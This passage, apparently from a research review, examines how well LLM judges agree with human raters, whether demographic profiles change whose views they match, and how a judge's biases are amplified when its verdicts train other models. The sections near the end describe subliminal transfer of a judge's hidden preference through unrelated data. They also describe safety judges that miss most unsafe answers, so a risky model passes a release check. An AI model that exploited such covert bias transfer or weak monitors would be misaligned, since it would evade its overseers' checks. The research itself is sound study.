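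Rescaling can correct the spread of the judges' scores without improving agreement on which answers are better. When Mukherjee and colleagues adjusted the scores to match the human distribution, the angles changed by less than half a degree.

### Larger panels and further training

Larger panels of judges agreed more closely with people. The table gives the angle between each panel's average and the average of two people. For comparison, it also gives the angle between a third person and the average of the same two.

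| Criterion | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 75.4° | 71.2° | 67.6° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 69.1° | 65.5° | 63.8° |
| Task's requirements | 60.7° | 55.5° | 51.2° | 56.4° |

Two judges together did better than one person on the task's requirements, but even five did worse than one person on language and hallucinations. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that an unlimited panel would level off at 66.5° for language and 64.6° for hallucinations, so it would never match one person on either criterion.

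That estimate is probably too pessimistic. It assumes that each added judge improves the result about 0.6 times as much as the one before, but under the variance formula the gains shrink more slowly. Applied to the judges' correlations with one another, the formula gives a limit of about 65° for language, close to one person's 64.4°, and about 61° for hallucinations, better than one person.

The main conclusion still holds after this correction. An unlimited panel of people would reach about 43° on both criteria, because averaging would remove their individual errors and leave the view they share. A large panel of judges might match one person but would remain far from people's shared view.

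Weighting the judges unequally did not make their combined scores match the human scores either. The best weighted combination predicted 45% of the variance in average human scores for the task's requirements and about 20% for the other two criteria. Some of the remaining variance is unpredictable noise in the human scores. Excluding that noise, the combination predicted roughly 60% of the variance for the task's requirements and a third for the others.

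Mukherjee and colleagues then trained three open models, Sarvam-M, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse, on human scores and preferences for health answers. The spread of the models' scores rose from 32% to 108% of the human spread, but the angle between the models' scores and the human scores fell only from 87.7° to 87.1°. At most 3.5% of the change in the models' scores, measured by squared length, was in the direction of the human scores. Training mostly exaggerated the models' existing rankings or changed their scores in ways unrelated to the human scores.

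These angles may understate the improvement because they measure only the worst-matched direction across the four criteria. The correlation with people rose from 0.081 to 0.132, a large relative gain from a very low base. Training also reduced agreement on completeness. Sarvam-M reached 0.184 when its prompt included a few human-scored answers, compared with 0.123 for GPT-5.5 without examples.

### Weaknesses of the Indian study

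The comparison with people relies on only five of the 42 judges: GPT-4, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 scored only the health data, where the researchers had to merge 15 people's ratings without knowing who gave which score, so they couldn't calculate how well those people agreed. The judges' average correlation with them was 0.09, which could reflect poor judging, inconsistent human ratings or both. A different group of raters might also have given a very different result, as Narayanan found with SummEval's experts and crowdworkers.

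Three raters per answer are enough to compare a judge with a held-out person, but they show only roughly how people's opinions vary. In Bengali, two judges correlated with each other 0.227 more than a judge did with people, but in Telugu the difference was only 0.005.

The claim about checkable answers depends on a single criterion, hallucinations, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective. But whether an answer contains unsupported content is often a factual question, so the judges may have done worse on this criterion because of gaps in knowledge rather than a difference in values.

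None of the criteria directly concerns hierarchy, emotion or harm. The closest evidence comes from a few health questions that the researchers selected as illustrations. In one, a Kannada speaker asks how to complain about a local health centre that demands money. According to the study, judges focused on whether the answer fully described the complaints procedure. People also cared whether it recognised that the user might fear retaliation and still depend on the centre for treatment.

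### Tests with newer judges

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three fast models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and Jev, a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of text. The table gives weighted kappas for the seven datasets with graded scales. The last column compares one rater with the average of the others.

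| What they scored | Between judges | Judges and human labels | One rater and the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single dialogue turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistants' replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in Topical-Chat | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies in PersonaChat | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

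In every dataset, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Yet in four of the six datasets with several raters, they matched the labels better than one rater matched the others. This comparison slightly favors the judges, because the labels average all the ratings, while each rater is compared with an average that leaves out their own. Even so, these results are much better than those on language and hallucinations in India.

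If human ratings are noisy, even perfect judges will agree more with one another than with people, so high agreement between judges does not prove that they share a bias. Their mistakes are better evidence. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the other judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, whereas about 50% would be expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies also made those errors.

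*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other, even in subjective domains. He et al. show that the way items are selected can produce such a result by accident. On code summaries that divided human raters, GPT-4-turbo seemed to judge content better than people did. But when the researchers put a person in the judge's place, that person also seemed better than the other raters. Choosing items because certain raters disagree on them lowers those raters' measured agreement, but not that of a rater who played no part in the selection. Across all items, the best judges from the original studies did worse than a held-out person.

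Other favourable results are harder to dismiss. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, the judge correlated with the mean of 16 experts at 0.715, while two experts correlated with each other at 0.158. Averaging the experts' scores explains only part of this gap, because a judge no better than a single expert would have correlated with the mean at only about 0.34. But most scores were near the top of the scale, which makes both correlations unstable. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5 followed the average human rating better than 29 of 36 participants did and was about as informative as two raters. Averaging more people improved agreement substantially, but averaging more judges helped only modestly, as the variance formula predicts when judges share errors.

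Judges also did well when the question was specific. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge and six people decided whether chatbot replies broke particular rules about undesirable behaviour. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges agreed with the combined labels of five experts at kappas of 0.77 to 0.84, within the range for pairs of experts. Combined labels are easier to match than one expert's, but each expert also agreed with the judges at 0.66 to 0.88.

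Agreement among judges may be more useful for finding domains where they match people poorly than for measuring how closely they match. In the study of 300 chatbot replies, the five traits ranked in the same order by agreement among judges as by agreement between judges and people, with guardedness highest and deference lowest. Five traits are too few to establish a rule, but a developer who sees judges disagree about deference has good reason to collect human ratings for that trait first. But the judges' high agreement on guardedness would have overstated how closely they matched people.

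## Whose judgments does a judge reproduce, and can a prompt change that?

When groups of raters disagree, a judge cannot match them all. Some developers try to choose which group it matches by telling it to answer as, say, a Black woman or a person in their sixties, a technique called demographic prompting. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested whether this works with 23 open-weight judges from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, OLMo and Qwen families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

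The judges rated the politeness of workplace emails, the intimacy of Twitter posts and the offensiveness of Reddit comments on five-point scales. The human ratings came from a dataset made for *Beyond Demographics* (2025) that records each rater's gender, age, race and education. After dropping very small groups, the researchers had 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts, or about six per text.

They compared the probabilities a judge gave to the five grades with the spread of grades from each group. To get an alignment score, they divided the earth mover's distance between the two by 4, the largest distance possible, and subtracted the result from 1. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a drop of 0.25 means the judge's answers are one full grade further from the group's.

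One comment in the data criticises old politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Four men graded its offensiveness 2, 2, 3 and 3, while four women gave it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, so comparing averages would miss the wider spread among the women. Without a profile, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.76 against the men and 0.64 against the women. Adding a man's profile raised its score against the men to 0.91. Adding a woman's profile raised its score against the women only to 0.67, because the model gave an 84% probability to "not offensive at all" and almost none to the higher grades that two of the women chose.

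### The default perspective

Without a profile, the judges were generally closest to White and college-educated raters. The study included both base models, which have only learned to predict text, and instruction-tuned models, which were further trained to follow requests. Alignment was higher with White than with Black raters by 0.089 in base models and by 0.047, or about a fifth of a grade, in instruction-tuned models.

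Part of the gap arises because many texts had only one Black or Asian rater, and a single grade is harder to match than a spread of grades. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random rating per group for each text, most of the gap in base models disappeared. The gap also shrank in the instruction-tuned models, but it remained in all of them. The default therefore seems real in instruction-tuned models, which developers normally use as judges, though its size is uncertain.

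Which raters a judge matches most closely also varies by domain. On politeness, all 12 instruction-tuned judges were closer to White than to Black raters, but half were closest to Asian raters. On offensiveness, the gap between White and Black raters fell to 0.023, and nine of the 12 judges were closest to people with a high-school education or less. The "White and college-educated" pattern is an average over three tasks, and the education part is wrong for most of these judges on offensiveness.

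Gender made almost no difference. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, and most instruction-tuned models to the youngest. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) found a similar age pattern in GPT-4o and Claude. Their offensiveness ratings were 0.01 points further from a person's for each year of the person's age, a difference of 0.4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. Age had no effect on how close their politeness ratings were to a person's.

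### What a profile changes

Adding a profile raised average alignment for 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned judges, it raised alignment for five, did not change it for two and lowered it for five. The effect on these judges averaged near zero but varied widely between groups and tasks.

On offensiveness, telling an instruction-tuned judge to answer as a Black person lowered its alignment with Black raters by 0.074, or about 0.3 of a grade. The matching prompts lowered alignment by 0.035 for Asian raters and for women, and by 0.087 for Black women. On intimacy, only the Black profile reliably lowered alignment (by 0.018). On politeness, no minority profile lowered alignment.

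Larger judges matched people better overall, but profiles did not help them more than they helped smaller judges. The correlation between a judge's size and the benefit of a profile was 0.02.

The effect of a profile also depended on its wording. In the main prompt, profiles slightly improved alignment with White raters and with men but reduced it with Black raters. When the prompt was instead an interview in which the judge states its own identity, the average effect in instruction-tuned models was negative for all 16 groups.

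### Why offensiveness and politeness differ

To find the cause, Occhipinti and colleagues compared how far each group's average rating was from the average of all raters with how far the profile shifted the judge's ratings. The table shows the results for instruction-tuned judges, with the five grades rescaled to a 0 to 1 range.

| Group | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: judge's shift | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: judge's shift |
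|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

Women found the comments about as offensive as everyone else did, but a woman's profile made judges rate them as clearly more offensive. Black raters did find the comments more offensive, and a Black rater's profile exaggerated the difference by about half. The researchers conclude that a profile activates a stereotype of the group. They slightly overstate the result when they say that profiles raised offensiveness ratings for every group, since the White and male profiles lowered them a little.

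The loss of alignment with Black raters makes sense if the judges already rated the comments as more offensive than people did. Any rise would then take them further away, and a rise of 0.080 would lower alignment by about the same amount, close to the 0.074 observed. Exaggeration alone cannot explain the loss, because a judge that started at the average of all raters would have moved from 0.052 below Black raters' ratings to 0.028 above them, which is closer. Across judges and profiles, the more a profile raised the offensiveness rating, the more alignment fell (a correlation of −0.93).

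Without a profile, the judges rated politeness too low, averaging 0.38 against 0.58 for people, so the same upward push helped. Asian raters found the emails slightly less polite than others did, at about 0.55. An Asian profile would raise a typical judge's rating from 0.38 to about 0.41, which is closer to Asian raters' ratings even though they rated the emails lower than other groups did, not higher. Only five of 11 profiles moved politeness ratings in the direction of the group's real difference.

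Base models also seem to have improved by accident, because they overrated offensiveness and most profiles lowered their ratings. The Black profile, which should have raised ratings by 0.052 relative to the average, raised them by only 0.005. Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning causes the unequal effects, and their comparison of 11 matched pairs supports this. But the base models' alignment started 0.077 lower, so they had more room to improve.

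The study covers three English-language tasks and does not test any of the leading closed models. Its results are a reason to check a judge's general error in a domain before adding a profile, because that error may determine whether the profile appears to work.

### Other tests of demographic prompts

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) also found that the benefits varied by domain. The study tried every combination of the demographic details available in five datasets, using five small open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

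| Domain | Models that did better with some profile | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4 of 5 | Mistral's weighted kappa rose from 0.276 to 0.323 with LGBTQ status and political affiliation |
| Sentiment | 3 of 5 | gains were modest |
| Emotion | 3 of 5 | Mistral's accuracy rose by 12.9 percentage points, mainly thanks to age |
| Offensiveness | 2 of 5 | race was the only detail that helped |
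| Politeness | 1 of 5 | adding race lowered Llama's weighted kappa from 0.349 to 0.252 |

The politeness result differs from that of Occhipinti and colleagues, although both studies took their emails from the same dataset. The studies used different models and measures, so a profile that doesn't harm one judge's performance may harm another's.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues report that agreement was usually best when the prompt included one to three details and fell when it included all of them. Chance may exaggerate this pattern. Eight details can form 56 different sets of three but only one set of eight, and the best of 56 results is likely to look better than a single result. Still, including all the details made agreement on toxicity significantly worse for most models, so it is not a safe default.

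Results can also depend on whether a study scores predictions of individuals or of groups. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both on three datasets in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. In prompted models, profiles barely improved predictions of whether one person would find a text offensive. Balanced accuracy was 0.587 without a profile and at most 0.589 with one. But the mean squared error in predicting the share of a group who would find it offensive fell from 0.263 to 0.230, and the error for all raters together fell from 0.191 to 0.128 in the best version.

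Wang and colleagues explain that averaging cancels much of the personal variation between raters, which makes a small group effect easier to see. In their data, no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people who rated the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

Some of the improvement in averages may be unrelated to groups. If 40% of raters find a comment offensive and a model without profiles answers "no" for everyone, its squared error is 0.4², or 0.16. If arbitrary profiles changed a fifth of its answers to "yes", the predicted share would rise to 20% and the error would fall to 0.2², or 0.04. When the researchers reduced the predictions for all raters to a yes or no, which removes most of this advantage, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.673 to 0.690.

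### Predicting four cultural quadrants

Demographic profiles leave out most differences between countries, so Saakyan and colleagues tested whether models could predict the majority safety verdict in each of the four quadrants of the Inglehart–Welzel map. They used 7,119 items from DICES-990, D3CODE and CREHate. They trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma 3 4B on part of the human data, but only prompted Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano to answer like raters from each quadrant.

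The models had to beat a rule that labels everything unsafe. If a share p of items is really unsafe, this rule finds all of them and is right p of the time, which gives an F1 of:

2p / (1 + p)

The models beat the rule on DICES-990 and CREHate but not consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with ratings from all four quadrants. On D3CODE, no model clearly beat the rule for the secular, survival-oriented quadrant or the traditional, self-expression quadrant. Larger models were not clearly better.

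This test is harder than it sounds because F1 doesn't count safe items that are labelled correctly. When 60% of items are unsafe, the rule scores 0.75. A model that finds 70% of the unsafe items and is right about 80% of those it flags also scores about 0.75, even though it labels 72% of all items correctly and the rule only 60%. The models may therefore have learned something about the quadrants, but the result doesn't justify using them in place of raters from those countries.

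The researchers then gave models the easier task of flagging items for human review. From D3CODE they took 485 texts that exactly one quadrant considered unsafe and 485 that every quadrant considered safe. After training on part of this set, Gemma 3 4B told the two kinds apart with an F1 of 0.72, and DeBERTa reached 0.71. Flagging everything would score 0.67, and only Gemma's improvement was statistically significant.

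Even a modest classifier could save work. If Gemma's recall and precision were both 0.72 in the balanced test, then in a set of 100 contested and 900 safe texts, it would flag about 324, including 72 of the contested ones. Reviewers from several quadrants would read about a third of the texts but miss 28 contested ones. A developer would first need enough local ratings to train the classifier.

### When a model's estimate beats a person's answer

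Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, argue for using models because researchers often want a group's average opinion, and one member's answer is a poor estimate of it. If 70% of women find a comment toxic, a randomly chosen woman's yes or no has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. A model that estimates the share at 60% has a squared error of 0.01.

Direct answers from random group members are unbiased estimates of the group's average, but they vary widely. A model's estimates are somewhat biased but vary very little, so they compare best with people's when only a few direct answers are averaged.

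The main test used 120 online comments. On average, about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people gave their own rating of each comment. Other people and a range of models then estimated what percentage of each group would call the comment toxic. A single estimate from a strong GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct ratings. It was also more accurate than one person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group.

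People did worse when estimating for a group they did not belong to, especially when women estimated men's views. Amin and colleagues suggest that such people know too few members of the group and also project their own standards onto it. If each mistake alone would make the estimate 0.1 too low, the two together produce a squared error of 0.04, twice the 0.02 obtained by adding their separate squared errors.

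A model is therefore most likely to have the advantage when there are few ratings per item, the group is large and varied, or the available people are outsiders. It does less well when the group is rare or narrowly defined. In a chatbot safety dataset, all 16 models made larger errors as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. However, several models estimated the views of young men with little education better than those of young people in general.

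Reasoning can make estimates worse. Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target of a comment containing the words "MEN ARE TRASH" and estimated that 42% of them would call it toxic, when 89% did. Amin and colleagues call this criterion drift, because the model applies a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people would respond. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning usually helped group and population estimates, but their prompts made the model estimate how a broad population would react before considering how the rater might differ.

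Post-training also had mixed effects. It cut the variance of Gemma 3 12B's estimates for women from about 0.033 to 0.001 but raised their average bias from 0.009 to 0.098. For a single estimate, the drop in variance outweighed the added bias.

### Do these results conflict?

Amin and colleagues compare a model with a few people, while Occhipinti and colleagues compare a judge that has a profile with the same judge without one, so they can both be right about the same group. Suppose Black raters' average offensiveness rating for a comment is 0.50 and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.30, so one rater's expected squared error is 0.09. A judge that answers 0.55 without a profile has a squared error of 0.0025. If a profile adds 0.08 to that answer, the squared error rises to about 0.017. The profile makes the judge much less accurate, but the judge is still about as accurate as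 the average of five Black raters, which has an expected squared error of 0.018.

The questions also differ. Estimating the percentage of a group that would object requires only an average, whereas Occhipinti and colleagues asked the judge to answer as a member of the group and compared the whole spread of grades. A model could correctly estimate that half of a group objects but still give almost all its probability to one answer when asked to respond as a member.

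Amin and colleagues found a limit to their own case. A model can get a good average score by knowing roughly how toxic a comment is, without knowing anything about the group, so they checked whether estimates captured the difference between two groups' ratings of each comment. For men and non-binary people, the estimated and real differences correlated at 0.31 when people made the estimates. The correlation was between 0.05 and 0.08 for three strong reasoning models, although GPT-5.1 did about as well as people when it used less reasoning. For women and men, the best models reached 0.34, which was not significantly different from people's results.

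So a model may estimate how toxic women in general find a comment better than one or two ratings would. The result gives much weaker support for using a model to find where a small minority disagrees with everyone else. Amin and colleagues used only data on toxicity or chatbot safety, and they warn against extending the result to political or cultural values without new tests.

### Past ratings and stated values

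Other studies support the LeWiDi finding that a person's past ratings predict their next rating better than demographics do. *Beyond Demographics* reports that training models on demographic details did not significantly improve predictions of individual ratings, while training on each person's own ratings improved them by a relatively large margin.

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short description of the values behind some of a person's ratings. Gemma 2 9B then used the description to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers tested Gemma on people whose data had not been used to train it, unlike in the LeWiDi competition.

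Past ratings improved predictions most. The written descriptions kept more than 70% of that improvement in the four largest datasets, which covered hate speech, chatbot safety, moral judgments and American political opinions. Demographics added little except on political opinions, where party affiliation was highly informative. Another advantage of descriptions is that raters can read them and object to them.

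The same study suggests that some domains divide people into fewer camps than others. Sorting raters into just two groups by the similarity of their value descriptions kept 60% of the useful information about chatbot safety ratings and 51% for political opinions. For hate speech and moral judgments, even eight groups kept much less than individual descriptions did. A few kinds of rater might therefore be enough for a developer in the first two domains, but not in the others.

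Describing people's values in a prompt can also improve predictions for whole countries. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) turned real people's answers to World Values Survey questions into descriptions and had 12 models use them to answer other questions from the same survey. For most combinations of model and country, these descriptions predicted average answers better than prompts that named the country or gave demographic details. The gains were largest for countries such as Ghana, where the other prompts did badly. The method needs survey data from each country, and the study tested survey answers rather than judgments of texts.

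Even with the value descriptions, the models' answers varied much less than people's, so the researchers had to widen the distributions afterwards. An older study by Sarumi and colleagues shows the same problem with demographic profiles. When Llama 2 13B played the six raters of the HS-Brexit dataset, the personas agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.58 to 0.81, compared with 0.35 for the real people.

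The most direct test with judges is *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), by He, Qi and colleagues. Thirty-two trained raters compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, with "neutral" as a third option, and explained their choices. The researchers gave judges examples of one rater's choices and explanations and asked them to predict that rater's other choices. In the recommended set-up, which gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight examples, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness.

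Across all 64 set-ups, however, the average gains were only 2.8 and 1.4 percentage points. Another rater's examples worked less well, so part of the gain did come from information about the individual. But on average the method was not significantly better than always predicting the rater's own most frequent answer. When a rater disagreed with the majority, the judges predicted the rater's answer 36% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options.

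## What happens when a judge's values are used to train or oversee other models?

When an automated judge's verdicts are used to train another model, the judge's leanings can change how that model answers its users, rather than just affecting a benchmark ranking. For example, training with a judge that slightly prefers advice to put oneself before one's family could, under some conditions, produce a chatbot that gives such advice almost every time.

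### From verdict to behaviour

Developers first trained chatbots on human judgments. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in March 2022, people ranked a model's answers, a reward model learned to predict those rankings, and further training made high-scoring answers more likely. Later that year, Anthropic's constitutional AI replaced people's judgments about harm with a model's. The model compared pairs of answers using short written principles, and its choices, known as AI feedback, helped train the reward model. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, points out that charts in both papers reduce varied judgments to one number, a "win rate" for InstructGPT and a combined accuracy for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness for constitutional AI.

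By 2026, a judge's scores often served directly as the training reward. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) describes much of the training that follows a model's initial training on text as relying on automated judges and a method called GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), for example, small Qwen models wrote eight answers to each question, and one judge scored them against criteria written for that question. A larger model graded the trained models afterwards.

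GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then usually divides the result by the spread of the group's scores. Marking every answer one point too low therefore doesn't affect training, but a tiny preference for one kind of answer can affect it a lot. Suppose a group has eight equally good answers, and the judge gives 7.1 to the four that favour independence and 7.0 to the four that favour family duty. After the division, they score +1 and −1, just as they would if the judge had given them 9 and 5. Differences in quality would normally widen the spread and weaken this effect, so it is largest when the answers differ in little except their values.

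Judges can also influence which models a developer releases. A developer might run thousands of risky prompts through a new model and release it only if a judge calls fewer than 3% of the answers unsafe. Suppose the judge misses 65% of unsafe answers, about the share of violations the Pluralis ensemble missed in the best-behaved models, and raises no false alarms. If 6% of a model's answers are unsafe, the judge will flag only 2.1% of its answers, and the model will pass the test.

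### How training can amplify a small preference

Suppose a judge compares an individualist answer with a family-oriented one and prefers the individualist answer 60% of the time. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns differences in reward into probabilities of being preferred:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

A preference of 60% means odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the difference in reward is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

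The standard training objective rewards high-scoring answers but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before training, π is the model after training, and KL measures how far apart their answer probabilities are. A large β keeps the model close to where it started. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution by setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero, which gives:

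log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + constant

Subtracting this equation for answer B from the one for answer A removes the constant and shows that training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). In the example, the factor is 1.5 to the power 1/β.

| β | Factor applied to the odds | Individualist share if it starts at 50% | If it starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
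| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% | 94% |

At β = 1, a model that began evenly split simply copies the judge's 60%. At β = 0.1, it gives the individualist answer about 98% of the time. (Some papers write the formula with β in place of 1/β, so a large β there means a weak penalty.)

The formula doesn't depend on who made the judgments. If 60% of human raters preferred the individualist answer, training on their choices would amplify the majority in the same way. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) stress that the distortion remains even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. In their simplest example, 51% of people prefer one answer, and training without the penalty makes the model give that answer every time. With the penalty, the trained model matches the reward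 model exactly only if β is 1 and the starting model is evenly split, which real models seldom are. When Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the starting model often favoured one almost completely.

One proposed fix is to replace the penalty with a term that rewards varied answers, so that each answer's probability matches its share of preferences. The plain version made a small model produce gibberish, because most of the enormous number of possible texts are meaningless. A version restricted to plausible texts reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% and 41% in two models. The method would stop a 60% preference from becoming 98%, but if the 60% came from a biased judge, the model would still copy the bias.

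The example also assumes that the judge is equally undecided on every question. Suppose instead that it firmly prefers the individualist answer on 60% of questions and the family-oriented answer on the other 40%. A reward model that could tell those questions apart would push the trained model to one extreme on each question, but the overall share of individualist answers would stay near 60%. Training is therefore most likely to amplify the average when the reward model learns a general preference for individualist answers. The 98% figure describes the best solution to the training objective, and training may stop well before reaching it.

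### Whose opinions do reward models reward?

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer, and Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to 100%. She then used the earth mover's distance to compare these shares with the answers of 60 social groups.

How closely the scores matched people overall depended most on the choice of reward model. On a second dataset, PRISM, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. But the models tended to match the same groups best. Their rankings of the groups correlated at 0.67 on average, with higher correlations for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83) than for ethnic groups (0.30). The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less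 formal education.

This differs from the average pattern among instruction-tuned judges, which were closest to White and college-educated raters, so a finding about one kind of automated grader may not hold for another. The method may also explain part of the result. Reward scores have no natural scale, and a model whose scores differ little will seem to have evenly spread opinions and so look closest to whichever groups gave the most evenly spread answers.

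Telling the reward models to answer as a member of a group had little effect, and most models matched the group better without the instruction. Elle collected most of the data in 2024. The study shows what the reward models favour, but Elle did not train any language models with these rewards, so it does not show what a model trained on them would learn.

Some of these leanings come from the language model on which a reward model is built. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about agency, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about communion, such as "love" and "friends".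 When one developer trained a model of each kind on the same preferences, the Llama version's top answer was "Freedom" and the Gemma version's was "Love".

To rule out other causes, the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Using more data reduced the gap, but removing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons. That amount of data still did not close the gap between either model and one based on Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did.

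A developer who trains only on human preferences can still introduce a bias toward certain values through the reward model. The experiments' main limitation is that they mostly test one-word answers. A reward model that scores "freedom" above "love" might not score individualist advice about caring for a parent above other advice.

### Does the tilt reach the trained model?

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion as the models were trained. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed, and two of the researchers agreed with 92% of a sample of its labels.

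The models' positions changed most during fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. Models trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, became more neutral, while those trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written answers, more often took a supportive position. The models seem to have learned these positions from their examples, since 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca answers were supportive. A model can therefore pass on its values by writing examples as well as by judging answers.

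Training on preferences came next, using two popular datasets, one of which, UltraFeedback, has AI-generated labels. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage changed values very little, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly differed in style. But some of their results show larger changes. On climate change, the share of supportive answers rose by 20 percentage points with one training method and 27 with another.

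They also built a dataset in which the answers in each pair took opposite sides, and labelled the supportive side as preferred. For a small Llama model on immigration, the shift towards support depended heavily on the method:

| Training method | How it uses the preferences | Shift towards support |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | learns directly from pairs, relative to the starting model | 0.53 |
| SimPO | learns directly from pairs, without the starting model | 0.15 |
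| PPO | trains a reward model, then uses the penalised objective | 0.00 |

PPO uses the objective from the amplification example, so a preference in the labels does not always produce a large change in practice. The PPO-trained model did change more when the researchers lowered β, as the formula predicts. For DPO, they report larger changes with a higher β, which does not fit the standard formula.

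Training on preferences based on national values can also shift a model's values. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned survey answers from 20 countries into about 500,000 comparisons. For each respondent, language models wrote a realistic dilemma, a reply that fitted the person's survey answers and a contrasting reply. The researchers then trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. To avoid testing on the same kind of survey, they compared the trained models with country scores from GLOBE, a study of cultural values among managers. The trained models' average error was up to 27.7% lower than that of strong alternatives.

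An automated judge, GPT-5 Mini, scored the answers in that test, so Agarwal and colleagues also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan, who judged the trained models' answers more typical of their country's values than the alternatives. However, the researchers had chosen the 36 questions on which the judge's scores differed most, so the contrast would probably be weaker in ordinary use.

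In both studies, the researchers decided which values the labels would favour. Two other experiments began with a biased judge. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) biased a judge towards a particular animal and had it choose between lists of numbers written by another model. Training on those choices made the other model more likely to name the animal as its favourite, although the lists had nothing to do with animals. In some cases, a second round strengthened the effect. The result was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas.

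Kim and Choi found a similar effect with GRPO in 17 of 48 settings. The effect disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward on which two differently biased judges disagreed, which is good evidence that the judge's preference caused it. They also tested judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and in some settings the trained model's answers changed. But most effects were small, the trained models had fewer than two billion parameters, and Kim and Choi did not detect the effect when the judge came from another model family.

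These two experiments are a hard test because the judged texts contain no visible trace of the preference. The effect might be much larger when a judge reads advice about marriage or obedience, since it can reward the value directly, but neither experiment shows this.

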